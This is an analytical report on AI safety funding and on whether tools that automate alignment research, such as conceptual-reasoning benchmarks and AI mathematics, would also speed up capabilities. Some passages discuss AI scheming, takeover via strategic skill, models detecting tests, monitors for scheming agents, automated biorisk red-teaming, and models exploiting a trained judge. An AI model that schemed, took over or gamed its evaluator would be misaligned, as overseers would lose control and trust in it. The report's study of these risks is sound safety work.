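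In the first stage, reviewers assessed every proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. None of these criteria covers whether a project would help capabilities research. The third highlighted project shows why that might matter. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which would be useful for alignment. But they will also test whether a technical change to the model can make training converge faster and improve performance, which any lab would want. The grant may still be a good one, and reviewers may have discussed the issue in private, but the published criteria did not require them to.

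### Coefficient Giving's largest grant

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million in Coefficient Giving grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed more than thirteen times that amount to one organisation.

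Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) describes the recipient, Resolution, as a non-profit founded that June to align AI with humanity's interests. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution, and its staff come from the institute's alignment team and a research group called Timaeus. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder, Coefficient Giving, calls the $160 million its largest AI safety grant ever.

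Resolution is "investing heavily in automation". Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution hopes to give people good reason to expect it to be safe. It thinks the labs' experiments are unlikely to provide that. Its plan combines experiments with mathematical theory, partly because theory can help researchers choose among the many directions automated systems might explore.

In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation also argues for starting now, because frontier models can finally make real progress on theory, and theory offers more ways to check a result than the numerical score that Anthropic's agents chased. For instance, an automated checker can confirm a formal proof, though people still have to judge whether the theorem describes the AI system they care about.

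The grant shows that a major funder is willing to put $160 million into an organisation with automation at the centre of its plans. But the money pays for a whole research organisation, so not all of it counts as spending on tools. Coefficient Giving attributes bets of this size to high conviction, which is different from a test for spillover. It also moved quickly, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

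### A programme that did consider spillover

Coefficient Giving discussed the problem openly in a smaller programme. Its *Request for Proposals* invited applications for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, with a deadline of 6 February 2026. The funder planned to award $8–10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. Applicants could propose automated forecasters, fact-checkers or ways to measure whether a model can identify the limits of its knowledge. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such tools would help people anticipate problems. The tools could also help with alignment research, but that is not their main purpose.

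Coefficient Giving said that it had "seriously considered" whether the programme might speed up capabilities, either by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks. It decided that the overall effect was more likely to be good, because the sums were modest, the tools were for particular tasks, and better calibration and transparency should make AI safer. It also defined the scope to avoid encouraging abilities that would help a model act independently or deceive people.

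This is a judgement about the programme as a whole, not based on any measurement or threshold. Other funders can still use it to ask what data a project will release, what its benchmark will reward and which abilities it will not work on. One of the reasons for it, the modest size of the grants, applies less well to a larger programme and doesn't apply to a grant sixteen times as large as the entire call.

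In its call, Coefficient Giving also asked for work that AI companies might not do by default. It expected companies to fix errors that customers notice, such as invented court cases, but not subtler faults in reasoning. Funders of alignment tools could likewise ask whether a tool would exist without their grant. On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its forecasting fund. It would continue to assess the applications but expected to fund fewer projects than planned.

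### Small grants and a tool-building start-up

Manifund, an online grant platform, gives individuals called regrantors a budget to distribute as they see fit. Its *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, bringing the programme's total to $5.2 million since 2023. Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. Each regrantor decides how much weight to give concerns about spillover.

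In July 2023, two regrantors gave $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom and $2,500 to a project called Neuronpedia. Bloom and Neuronpedia later produced software that interpretability researchers now use widely, including at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These are tools for people studying models, not automated researchers, but they show that a useful research tool can start with little money.

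Manifund also claims a very large success from the $143,000 its regrantors gave in August 2023 to help start Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution. Manifund calculates that, if the grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme has given away in total. Because the calculation treats fundraising as the return, it shows that the regrantors spotted a team that a bigger funder would later support, but not that the research reduced any risk.

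Coordinal Research made the clearest attempt to sell this kind of tool from outside the labs. It planned to build tools for human alignment researchers and systems that could do some of the research themselves. It appealed for money on Manifund, mainly to pay for compute, and announced the first $10,000 from that appeal. The team estimated that a reasonably sized research target would cost about $100, not counting the specialised chips for running experiments. It hoped that working examples would persuade larger funders to pay for the rest.

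That didn't happen. By its founder's account, the company raised $125,000 from an investor and wound down in 2026. Coefficient Giving had considered a one-year, $1 million budget for automating research replication but turned it down because the team lacked research experience. That reason doesn't indicate what the funder thought about spillover.

Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that many gaps in the field persist mainly because it and other funders don't receive promising applications. Coordinal's experience is compatible with this, since funders may want more tool-builders and still reject the ones who apply, particularly if the work calls for strong software engineers who are also established researchers. Coefficient Giving was still looking for founders in September 2026, when its *Project Tailwind* called for people to launch ambitious AI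 safety initiatives. *Find funding fast* describes another source of help, a start-up incubator called Surplus that Manifund runs with a partner. Surplus had raised $1.5 million for its first group of companies, which will make software for the public good but need not work on alignment.

### Grants that the labs pay for

AI companies also fund outside research. The British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms that OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The fund's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI is quoted saying that its money does not influence which projects get funded. OpenAI thinks labs are best placed to do research that requires advanced models and a lot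 of compute, while outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, supports tools more directly through its AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that share more than $5 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that look for scheming in AI agents. The company Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biological risks, using software to search for ways to make a model give dangerous help. Both projects resemble the pipelines Hobbhahn recommends, and they are narrow enough that a capabilities team would probably gain less from them than from a general research agent.

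### How large the sums are

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares what eleven funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The table below shows six of the eleven funders. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

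| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

All eleven together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The forecasting call's planned budget of up to $10 million was less than 2% of the 2025 total. Resolution's $160 million would be about 9% of the 2026 total if all of it counted towards that year. If applied to money instead of people, Forethought's 30% would have been about $165 million in 2025, and the sceptical reader's 5% about $28 million. Neither proposed dividing money this way, and both were considering the whole field of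 existential risk.

Two funders in the table have very different attitudes to AI progress. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025 with money from Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, made 27 AI safety grants, but more of its AI work aims to speed up capabilities. Tallinn would presumably see spillover as a serious drawback, while Schmidt Sciences might not see it as a drawback at all. The total for each funder doesn't show how much paid for research tools.

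Nobody could work out that share from grant titles either. Funders usually describe a grant by its recipient or research topic, and one grant can pay for an engineer who both builds a scaffold and runs experiments with it. Coefficient Giving's $400 million includes only grants it has made public. Outsiders rarely learn which proposals a funder rejected, so they can't tell whether tools get little money because few people apply or because funders distrust the idea.

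Much more money may soon be available. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Only part of that would go to AI safety. But the donors' fortunes would come from the AI companies that safety research has to keep up with, and a tool that speeds up both safety and capabilities research could seem like good value to them.

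## The case for improving only the skills that safety research lacks

Funders who don't want to speed up capabilities research can pay to improve only the skills that alignment research needs and that AI companies have little commercial reason to develop. Most candidates are forms of judgement, such as clarifying a confused concept, noticing what could go wrong with a plan, or knowing how far to trust an argument. It is hard to tell whether a model is getting better at these, because nobody has a set of correct answers to grade it against.

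### Demski's two essays

Abram Demski made an early version of this case in 2024, after trying Claude and GPT-4 in his own work. They helped him program even when their code was bad, because he could keep pointing out errors until it ran. When he asked about the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, he got "garbage". This puzzled him, since both tasks involve turning a rough description into something formal. He thought a shortage of training data might explain part of the gap. The models also tended to agree with him and summarise his points instead of criticising them.

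In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski proposes pairing safety researchers who have their own approach to alignment with engineers who build AI tools for them. If a team's main approach is to automate alignment research, its work can become circular, with no separate research to test its tools on. Demski thought OpenAI's Superalignment team took this approach.

He also sketches feedback software. A researcher would highlight a faulty passage in a model's answer and choose or write a correction. The software would suggest a general rule to prevent the same mistake and show how that rule would change the model's other answers, so the researcher could revise the rule before it took effect. One commenter on the essay noted that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, so tools for philosophical work would help them less.

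By February 2025, Demski was more worried about answers that looked right but weren't. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the errors in proofs from OpenAI's o1. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses a scenario from another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, in which a lab asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, gets a convincing but wrong answer, and acts on it.

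Demski's remedy was to make models more coherent. A coherent model would apply what it knows in every context, follow reasons instead of defending an answer it has already chosen, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He suggested borrowing from logical induction, a mathematical theory for assigning sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Some people he knew thought this work was too dangerous because it could speed up capabilities. He argued that safety and capabilities researchers both wanted coherent models, and that some safety researchers should perhaps work on them and publish the results.

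A commenter objected that an AI that produces plausible nonsense is just an AI that doesn't work very well, so fixing it is ordinary capabilities research. If a project brings both helpful and dangerous abilities forward by one day, safety researchers gain nothing, because they could get the same better assistants by waiting.

Demski replied that a lab can quickly test whether a change improves its current model, but can't easily test what the change will lead to several generations later. An AI that is careless about long-term effects could therefore speed up AI development while misleading people about safety. He thought it would be much better for such an AI to answer "I don't know". He conceded that if labs would continue regardless of what their AI told them about the danger, safety researchers should not share these insights with them. His case therefore depends on labs being willing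 to listen, and a better model cannot guarantee that they will.

The commenter did support improvements that help safety work without removing the main obstacles to dangerous AI. This is a case for differential acceleration, the principle behind Greenblatt and Stastny's February 2026 argument.

### Handing work to the weakest AI that can do it

In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt and Stastny consider handing AI nearly all the work of aligning new AI systems, guarding against outside dangers and choosing a strategy. They would much prefer more time, but they expect that a lab may have to rush the handover. In that case, they would choose an AI only slightly more capable than the work requires, and they put that minimum at about the level of top human experts.

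Their main reason is that they expect weaker models to be less likely to scheme. People can also supervise a weaker model more easily on any given task, so they have a better chance of training it to do what they want when nobody can check its work. A weaker model would do less damage if someone stole or misused it, and people might still be able to regain control if they had misjudged it.

A weaker AI could still work fast enough. Greenblatt and Stastny think that an AI as capable as the best human experts could run more than 30 times faster than those experts. People would probably need at least a few months to make the handover safe, and compared with that wait, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than a person. The weaker AI could also decide for itself whether to build a smarter one, after much more analysis than people could manage.

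This AI would not have to be perfectly aligned or wise, as long as it could make its successors more so. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this can work, though they say the details are unclear. They tentatively estimate that if the first AI is good enough, it and its successors have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month. Most of the difficulty is in getting the first AI to that standard.

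An AI that automates safety research would need an unusual mix of skills. AI companies will probably make their models good at coding and running experiments without any encouragement. The skills that might lag are messy conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, making strategic decisions with little feedback, and epistemics (forming and revising beliefs well). If one of them lags, people have to wait for a generally stronger and more dangerous model before they can automate safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny want to improve the lagging skill directly, so that AI can do this work sooner relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones.

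They give three benefits of this approach. First, without it, an AI might become able to take over before any AI could fully automate safety work, though they think this is unlikely. Second, people could rely on a model that is less able to reason in ways nobody can observe, which makes hidden misalignment less likely. Third, the AI that automated safety work would have more time before other risks arose.

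They mostly think general usefulness is a poor target because raising it would "clearly accelerate AI progress". They allow an exception late in a period of very rapid AI progress, if nothing else would remove an obstacle to safety work. They are more open to pushing one narrow skill to an extreme, such as making a model superhuman at proofs for a research programme that depends on them. Some other skill would soon limit the research, but the speed-up could still be worthwhile.

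Greenblatt and Stastny argue that many thoughtful people in the field have judgement about AI risk that would be good enough in an AI. They name four who disagree enormously, among them Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and think an AI with judgement comparable to any of theirs would probably be acceptable. They are replying to the common objection that human safety researchers disagree so much that nobody knows what good judgement would look like. Mistakes on hard questions might make the work five times slower without ruining it, but this is a guess, and it assumes that the AI can correct a bad choice before the choice does permanent harm.

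Greenblatt and Stastny raise the most serious difficulty themselves. To do this work, an AI might have to learn from a few examples as efficiently as a top human expert. An AI that could do that might train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime and quickly become superhuman. People would then have no weak AI to hand the work to, however carefully they had shaped its skills. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI can do the work without learning so efficiently, but they have no solution if it can't.

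### Testing judgement without an answer key

Greenblatt and Stastny would test such an AI partly in fields that people already understand better than alignment. For example, developers could remove a field's later results from the training data and see whether the model makes sensible progress from what was known earlier, since experts would know how the research turned out. Developers could also deliberately train a model with poor supervision on short tasks, then use much better supervision to check its behaviour on longer, harder ones. If its behaviour gets much worse, they should not trust it on work that nobody can check.

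Tests that use fewer resources could guide day-to-day improvements, and an occasional larger test could confirm them. But in philosophy, people often can't get a reliable answer however long they spend, so a model might learn the graders' mistakes. The tests also rely on the model not scheming. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the process to be a mess if people have only a few months for it, and much easier if they have a few years.

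### Eliciting conceptual reasoning

A small team has started to build tests of this kind. According to Manifund's *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, the team originally aimed to study how AI systems reason about agents that they can predict but not influence, such as a copy of the same model facing the same choice. Chi Nguyen, one of the three researchers, received $80,050 in donations for the project through Manifund. Thomas Larsen worried that the team might make no progress on such a difficult subject, and that any progress might do harm, but he helped fund the project because he trusted the team.

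The researchers, now at Redwood Research, then turned to measuring and eliciting conceptual reasoning. They use this term for reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for settling them, though people can still make progress by arguing about them. The researchers wanted AI assistants for their own work as early as possible, and they believed conceptual research was more useful for AI safety than for capabilities.

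*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduces LMCA, a dataset in which experts grade arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can often agree that a particular objection to it is strong, irrelevant or confused. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness, how central its target is and how successfully it attacks that target, and they also give it an overall score.

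One item contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only describes a belief. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

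One of the dataset's scoring methods compares pairs of critiques of the same text. A model gets a penalty only when it ranks a pair in the opposite order from the human expert, and the penalty is the difference between the expert's two scores. Ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one therefore gets a larger penalty than reversing two similar ones. Random guessing gave an average penalty of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in that test, got 0.080.

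The results give mixed support to the idea that conceptual reasoning is neglected. Letting a model "think" for longer before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086 (lower is better), and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train such thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual reasoning. But newer and larger models generally did better, so the skill also seems to improve as models become more capable overall.

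The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests, and the dataset counts for 60% of the total score. One of the other tests checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For instance, a model should not think that two things are more likely to be true together than either is alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory.

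By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect reasoner would score only about 91, because the human ratings are noisy. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but not on this one, which suggests that conceptual reasoning is at least partly distinct from overall ability.

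These scores mostly measure how closely a model agrees with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques. The team had four to six people independently rate about 50 of them and then discuss their ratings, and people agreed with one another much more than with models. A model could also do well by recognising from the style who wrote each critique, because in the original dataset the critiques written by models were disproportionately weak and the team's own long ones were almost always strong. The consistency test can't detect a model whose beliefs are perfectly consistent but wrong.

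Researchers can also use the expert ratings to train a model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports lightly fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to predict the ratings. This closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8 across five ways of dividing the data. In one test set, the original model gave 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques a score of at least 0.9, while the trained model scored none of them that high. The improvement held on reworded critiques, so the model had not merely memorised their phrasing. A longer training run on only 262 critiques cut the error on one test set from 0.111 to 0.053.

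This is good evidence that a little expert data can bring out a skill the model was not fully using. But recognising a bad argument is easier than writing a good one. The next step would be to use the judge to train models to argue better, and the researchers expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The project still lacks an argument that the skill favours safety. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* makes this criticism while supporting the general aim. A model that reasons better can help align AI, but a misaligned model can use the same skill to gain control. The team has postponed the full argument, and Cooper's announcement of the index promises later posts "properly arguing the case for this kind of work". *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) doubts that anyone can improve such broad reasoning without also speeding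 up AI research.

WX Blog proposes measuring the desired skills alongside harmful ones such as strategic deception. Researchers could then see whether, for example, training a model to have more consistent beliefs also makes it better at deceiving people. The dataset is already available for such comparisons, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used it as one of several evaluations of retrained models. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning, so the researchers repeated the test with a limit four times as high. A funder comparing a safety skill with a harmful one would have to control for details like the length limit.

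### Turning AI mathematics into safety results

Mathematics has an advantage over philosophy because a computer can check a formal proof. AI is also getting better at mathematics quickly. In May 2026, WX Blog notes, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Another proposal from that month would build the infrastructure to turn this ability into safety results. It assumes that by early 2027, well before AI can automate AI research, AI will be able to prove almost anything provable that people can state precisely. If so, people could for a while learn to verify AI systems faster than AI improved.

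To use that period, researchers would need software for getting proofs out of models, better ways to write specifications (exact statements of what they want to prove), and organisations able to spend large sums on the work. Supporters think almost nobody is building a way to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. They argue that proofs matter most if alignment is hard, because even repeated testing can't guarantee how a model will behave in a new situation.

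The argument that theory helps safety more than capabilities is that capabilities researchers don't need much of it. They can try many things and keep whatever works, and deep learning has advanced for about two decades with little help from theory. Safety researchers, however, may have to build something that works the first time and every time after that.

But that record may not predict the future well. People made little use of theory partly because it was slow and difficult to produce, and this proposal would make it quick and easy. Fully understanding how training arrives at a solution could lead to better optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights. Silverstein and Ganguli already combine safety and capabilities aims by looking for a training method that is both more predictable and faster. The doubt about whether theory helps safety more than capabilities is therefore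 strongest if the proposal succeeds.

Counting proofs would be a bad measure of success, since a correct proof can be of the wrong theorem. Independent experts would have to judge whether each formal statement captures the original problem. Cryptographers make a similar judgment when they decide which unproven assumptions to rely on. They weigh proofs, failed attacks and intuition, and the consensus they reach can be wrong.

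Critics also say that hardly any well-defined mathematical problems have solutions that would help much with AI risk, because the hard part is turning a vague worry into mathematics, which a machine that only proves theorems can't do. Supporters answer that automated proofs would help people develop their concepts by letting them quickly work out what a definition implies and revise it. This seems plausible for questions that are already nearly mathematical, such as how to break a neural network into its working parts. Automated proofs would help much less with questions like whether different moral views would converge after enough reflection. Those questions first require the conceptual skill that Cooper and colleagues are trying to measure.

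### Making AI better at strategy

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), the cryptographer Wei Dai proposes making AI better at strategy. He suggests that a strategically competent AI might realise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous while it is still weak at alignment or philosophy, and might then persuade people to pause AI development or help them arrange a pause. This would give safety researchers another way to succeed without first solving the alignment of superintelligence. Dai offers the idea to people who are fairly confident that AIs near human level will be aligned but worry about what comes later.

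Dai warns that the effort could backfire if those AIs are not aligned, because better strategy would make it easier for them to take over. A reply to *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* extends the warning to moderately misaligned AIs, which might do little harm if they planned badly. One way to reduce the danger is to build tools that help groups of people think strategically, so that people still make the decisions.

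Other replies to Dai question whether the AI would want a pause. One guesses that an AI could improve itself a great deal in ways reasonably safe for the AI, in which case it would not share people's reason to stop. Another sees no reason why AIs wouldn't pass straight through the stage where they can recognise the danger but not deal with it. There is also a political difficulty. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that the labs will have the best models and the most computing power. If AI becomes good at lobbying, they can use it to argue against a pause more effectively than campaigners can argue for one.

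Nobody can rerun history to see whether a piece of strategic advice was right, so a test would have to measure a related skill. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest forecasting. Developers would avoid training the model directly on forecasts, give it ample resources and ask it to predict events that are missing from its data. To do well, it would have to decide which questions to investigate, weigh conflicting evidence and judge how much to trust its own methods. The developers could then compare its predictions with what happened. But a misaligned AI could forecast just as accurately as an aligned one, so they could not tell from a high score whether they had the kind of AI that Dai's proposal requires.

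## The objection that the tools would mostly speed up AI development

Plans to improve only selected skills depend on alignment research needing abilities that capabilities research mostly doesn't need. In 2026 a critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argued that both kinds of research lack much the same abilities. If so, a tool built for safety would also give AI companies something they need. The critic was responding to a group of related proposals, including those of Greenblatt and Stastny, Wei Dai and the conceptual-reasoning team, and acknowledged that many of the criticisms don't apply to all of them.

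### Shared weaknesses

Today's models are bad at forming and revising beliefs, bad at handling messy concepts, and unreliable on questions whose answers nobody can look up. These faults make them worse at alignment research and also at AI development, where someone has to judge which of many half-formed ideas deserves an expensive experiment. The critic therefore expects a technique that fixes these faults to speed up both.

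Aiming the technique at one narrow skill may not help. To make a model good at one kind of philosophical problem, a developer might have to draw out a general ability to deal with ill-defined questions. Other developers could then apply the same technique to their own problems, much as chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) began as a simple instruction and later inspired new training methods. The critic accepts that skill at philosophy alone would probably help alignment more than AI development, but doubts that a model can have it without being good at ill-defined questions in general. The critic would change their mind if shown examples of techniques that improved a narrow skill and had no wider use.

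Each weakness may still hurt one kind of research more than the other. In a forum discussion about which will be automated first, one commenter expected a period when AI can do tasks that take hours but not ones that take months. He thought this would badly hamper capabilities research, while many areas of alignment research could continue with short tasks. If he is right, a tool that breaks alignment problems into short pieces would speed up capabilities research less than one that keeps an agent working for weeks.

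### Work that needs calendar time

Faster AI progress does the most harm to work that needs calendar time and gains little from faster research. The critic's examples include campaigning for a pause and developing technology to verify how others use their computing power. These projects all have less time if AI arrives sooner, which the critic compares to taking workers away from all of them at once.

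Some alignment research may also take years no matter how many people work on it. A toy example on the Effective Altruism Forum supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. Suppose dangerous AI is 27 years away, and a tool completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings the danger forward by three years. That leaves 24 years, which is too short to solve the four long problems. The author used this example to argue against the common defence that a project is good because it advances alignment more than capabilities, and thought that most such projects do more harm than good.

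AI might also speed up work on the long problems. If it could think 30 times as fast as people, which Greenblatt and Stastny consider possible, 25 years of work would take ten months. But faster thinking would not help two governments trust each other any sooner. A funder who thinks safety depends on a treaty or a pause therefore has much more to lose from spillover than one who expects companies to race ahead regardless.

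### Spending on alignment directly

The critic would rather spend the effort on alignment itself and suggests two projects. One is a systematic study of midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on vast amounts of text and its final tuning. The other is work on models' ability to recognise when someone is testing them. Both seem to the critic as useful for an eventual handover to AI as better reasoning would be, with less risk and perhaps a better chance of success. This preference rests on a guess that trustworthy models will take longer to arrive than skilled ones, because larger models or deliberate training in research taste will probably supply the skill.

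That guess leaves out timing, which Cooper and colleagues, like Greenblatt and Stastny, consider crucial. If the skill comes by default only when the danger does, it comes too late to be of much use. The critic's alternatives also depend on human alignment researchers, who are scarce. But those alternatives don't require making AI better at reasoning, so a funder who can't estimate spillover has good reason to prefer them.

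The critic objects that improving these skills takes "a lot of unnecessary risk" when other work looks equally promising, but does not claim to know that it would do harm on balance. The critic is also unsure whether handing alignment research to AI is a good idea. This is an argument for ranking the tools below other projects, and it would be much weaker for a funder who had already paid for the best of those.

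### A dilemma for the tools' supporters

Supporters often say that conceptual reasoning is fairly easy to improve and that labs are ignoring it. But when discussing whether the tools would also speed up capabilities research, the critic finds, they say that pushing the frontier of AI is very hard because companies have invested billions and already taken the easy gains. The critic thinks it is difficult to believe both claims while also accepting that alignment and capabilities research require overlapping skills. If an easy improvement is still available and capabilities researchers could use it, companies haven't taken all the easy gains.

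The dilemma weakens if the skill has little commercial value. Companies might have exhausted the easy ways to make AI better at coding but never tried the easy ways to make it better at arguing about decision theory, because few customers would pay for that. A small team could then greatly improve that one skill while hardly affecting the pace of AI development.

But a company may also neglect a valuable skill because it can't measure it. This is closer to the explanation from Cooper and colleagues, who say that training relies on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models lag wherever nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof. They cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found in early 2026 that agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts, though they reportedly did exceptionally well when progress was easy to verify. An AI company would surely like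 agents with better judgement. If it can't train them because it lacks a good test, a dataset of expert ratings removes part of the obstacle.

Supporters therefore have to show that a skill is worth little to AI companies, not just that companies neglect it. This is easier to show for a test of how an AI should treat copies of itself than for a tool that judges arguments in general. The critic adds that open models, whose weights anyone can download, may be easier to advance than the labs' best models and may also be dangerous. An outside team too small to affect OpenAI might still speed up open models.

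### The exchange under Demski's 2025 essay

Demski wanted AI that produces fewer convincing but wrong answers, and a commenter objected that this was ordinary capabilities research. A reader defending Demski suggested that the work might bring helpful abilities forward by three days and dangerous ones by only one. The commenter replied that the true ratio was one to one. In the commenter's view, the main ability AI still needs to become a dangerous superintelligence is forming a correct and coherent understanding of any complex subject, which is exactly what Demski was trying to provide.

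The commenter then defended the advice to wait by arguing that better reasoning would arrive anyway, since nobody could build a superintelligence without it. Having it early would give extra time only if a second obstacle stood between good reasoning and superintelligence, and that obstacle were larger now than it will be later. The obvious candidate is computing power. If models learned to reason well today, a shortage of chips might delay superintelligence for some years, whereas in two decades there might already be enough chips. The commenter thought the world already had far more computing power than a superintelligence would need, but accepted that many people would disagree.

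Demski's side also argued that a model that extrapolates poorly does very well on tasks up to a certain difficulty and then fails suddenly, as if at the edge of a cliff. People test it on easier tasks, see excellent results and trust it too far, and the model may not notice its own blind spots either. They granted that a model without such cliffs would probably gain abilities much faster, but still thought self-improving AI was more dangerous with the cliffs than without them.

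Another answer was that AI might come to understand one or a few complex fields without understanding all of them. It might only need to produce new mathematical ideas for people to sort through. The commenter had already agreed that some tools are nearly harmless, such as JargonBot, which explains specialist terms to readers of LessWrong. JargonBot makes existing knowledge easier to use without making the model better at thinking. The one-to-one argument doesn't apply to such tools, but they are among the least ambitious a funder could pay for.

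### Who would use the tool first

Demski had faced a simpler version of the question in 2024, when he proposed working with safety researchers to build AI research assistants. A commenter asked whether people planning data centres or studying reinforcement learning wouldn't also want an AI that could collaborate on complex topics. The commenter thought the labs' plans and Demski's both amounted to building generally useful AI and hoping that "the good guys will be using it first".

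In reply, Demski distinguished his proposals by how easily they could be used outside safety research. His main idea was to train models on feedback from safety researchers. This would mostly improve the help those researchers asked for, and the project would keep checking that it did. The software for collecting feedback could serve any field, but he thought it would only somewhat worsen the problem AI companies already have of deciding when a model should refuse to help. He was more worried about connecting models to theorem-proving software, and conceded that the commenter's description fitted that proposal. Funders can use his answer as a rough guide, since feedback about alignment problems is harder to put to other uses than the software that gathers it.

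### Better reasoning and scheming

A newer objection would hold even if the tools had no effect on the pace of AI development. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what makes current models safe. On this account, the models people worry about are already somewhat misaligned, and the main reason they don't scheme is that they can't yet connect their scattered tendencies into a coherent aim and a plan. Better conceptual reasoning would make coherent, misaligned agents appear when AI's other abilities are less advanced, which would leave people less time to get useful work out of AI on narrower tasks.

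Supporters of improving conceptual reasoning call the danger "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines" in a passage that williawa quotes, but they expect the skill to speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming. Like the readers of Demski's essay, the two sides disagree about the relative size of a benefit and a harm. Making the tool narrower would not settle this disagreement, because williawa fears the narrow skill itself. The objection applies much less to tools that don't change a model's reasoning, such as software that runs standard safety tests.

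### The reply that AI companies are already going as fast as they can

One defence of outside tools is that they would add very little to what the companies are doing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, recounts a late-2026 study in which METR found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, or that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If computing power explains most of the gain, it still limits progress, which would count against the claim, made under Demski's essay, that no second obstacle remains.

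A grant of a few million dollars is small next to an effort of this size, but it could still do harm by speeding up AI development. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, and the disputed tools would help with poorly specified ones, which may matter more as the rest of the work speeds up. If a project takes eight weeks of running experiments and two weeks of deciding what to try, a tool that halves the deciding time saves a tenth of the total. If AI has already cut the experiments to one week, the same tool saves a third.

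*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* adds that gaps in markets close only under heavy competition among well-informed people. Coding agents seem to attract that kind of competition, but conceptual reasoning has attracted only a few small teams. An outside contribution to conceptual reasoning could therefore be a large share of the work on it.

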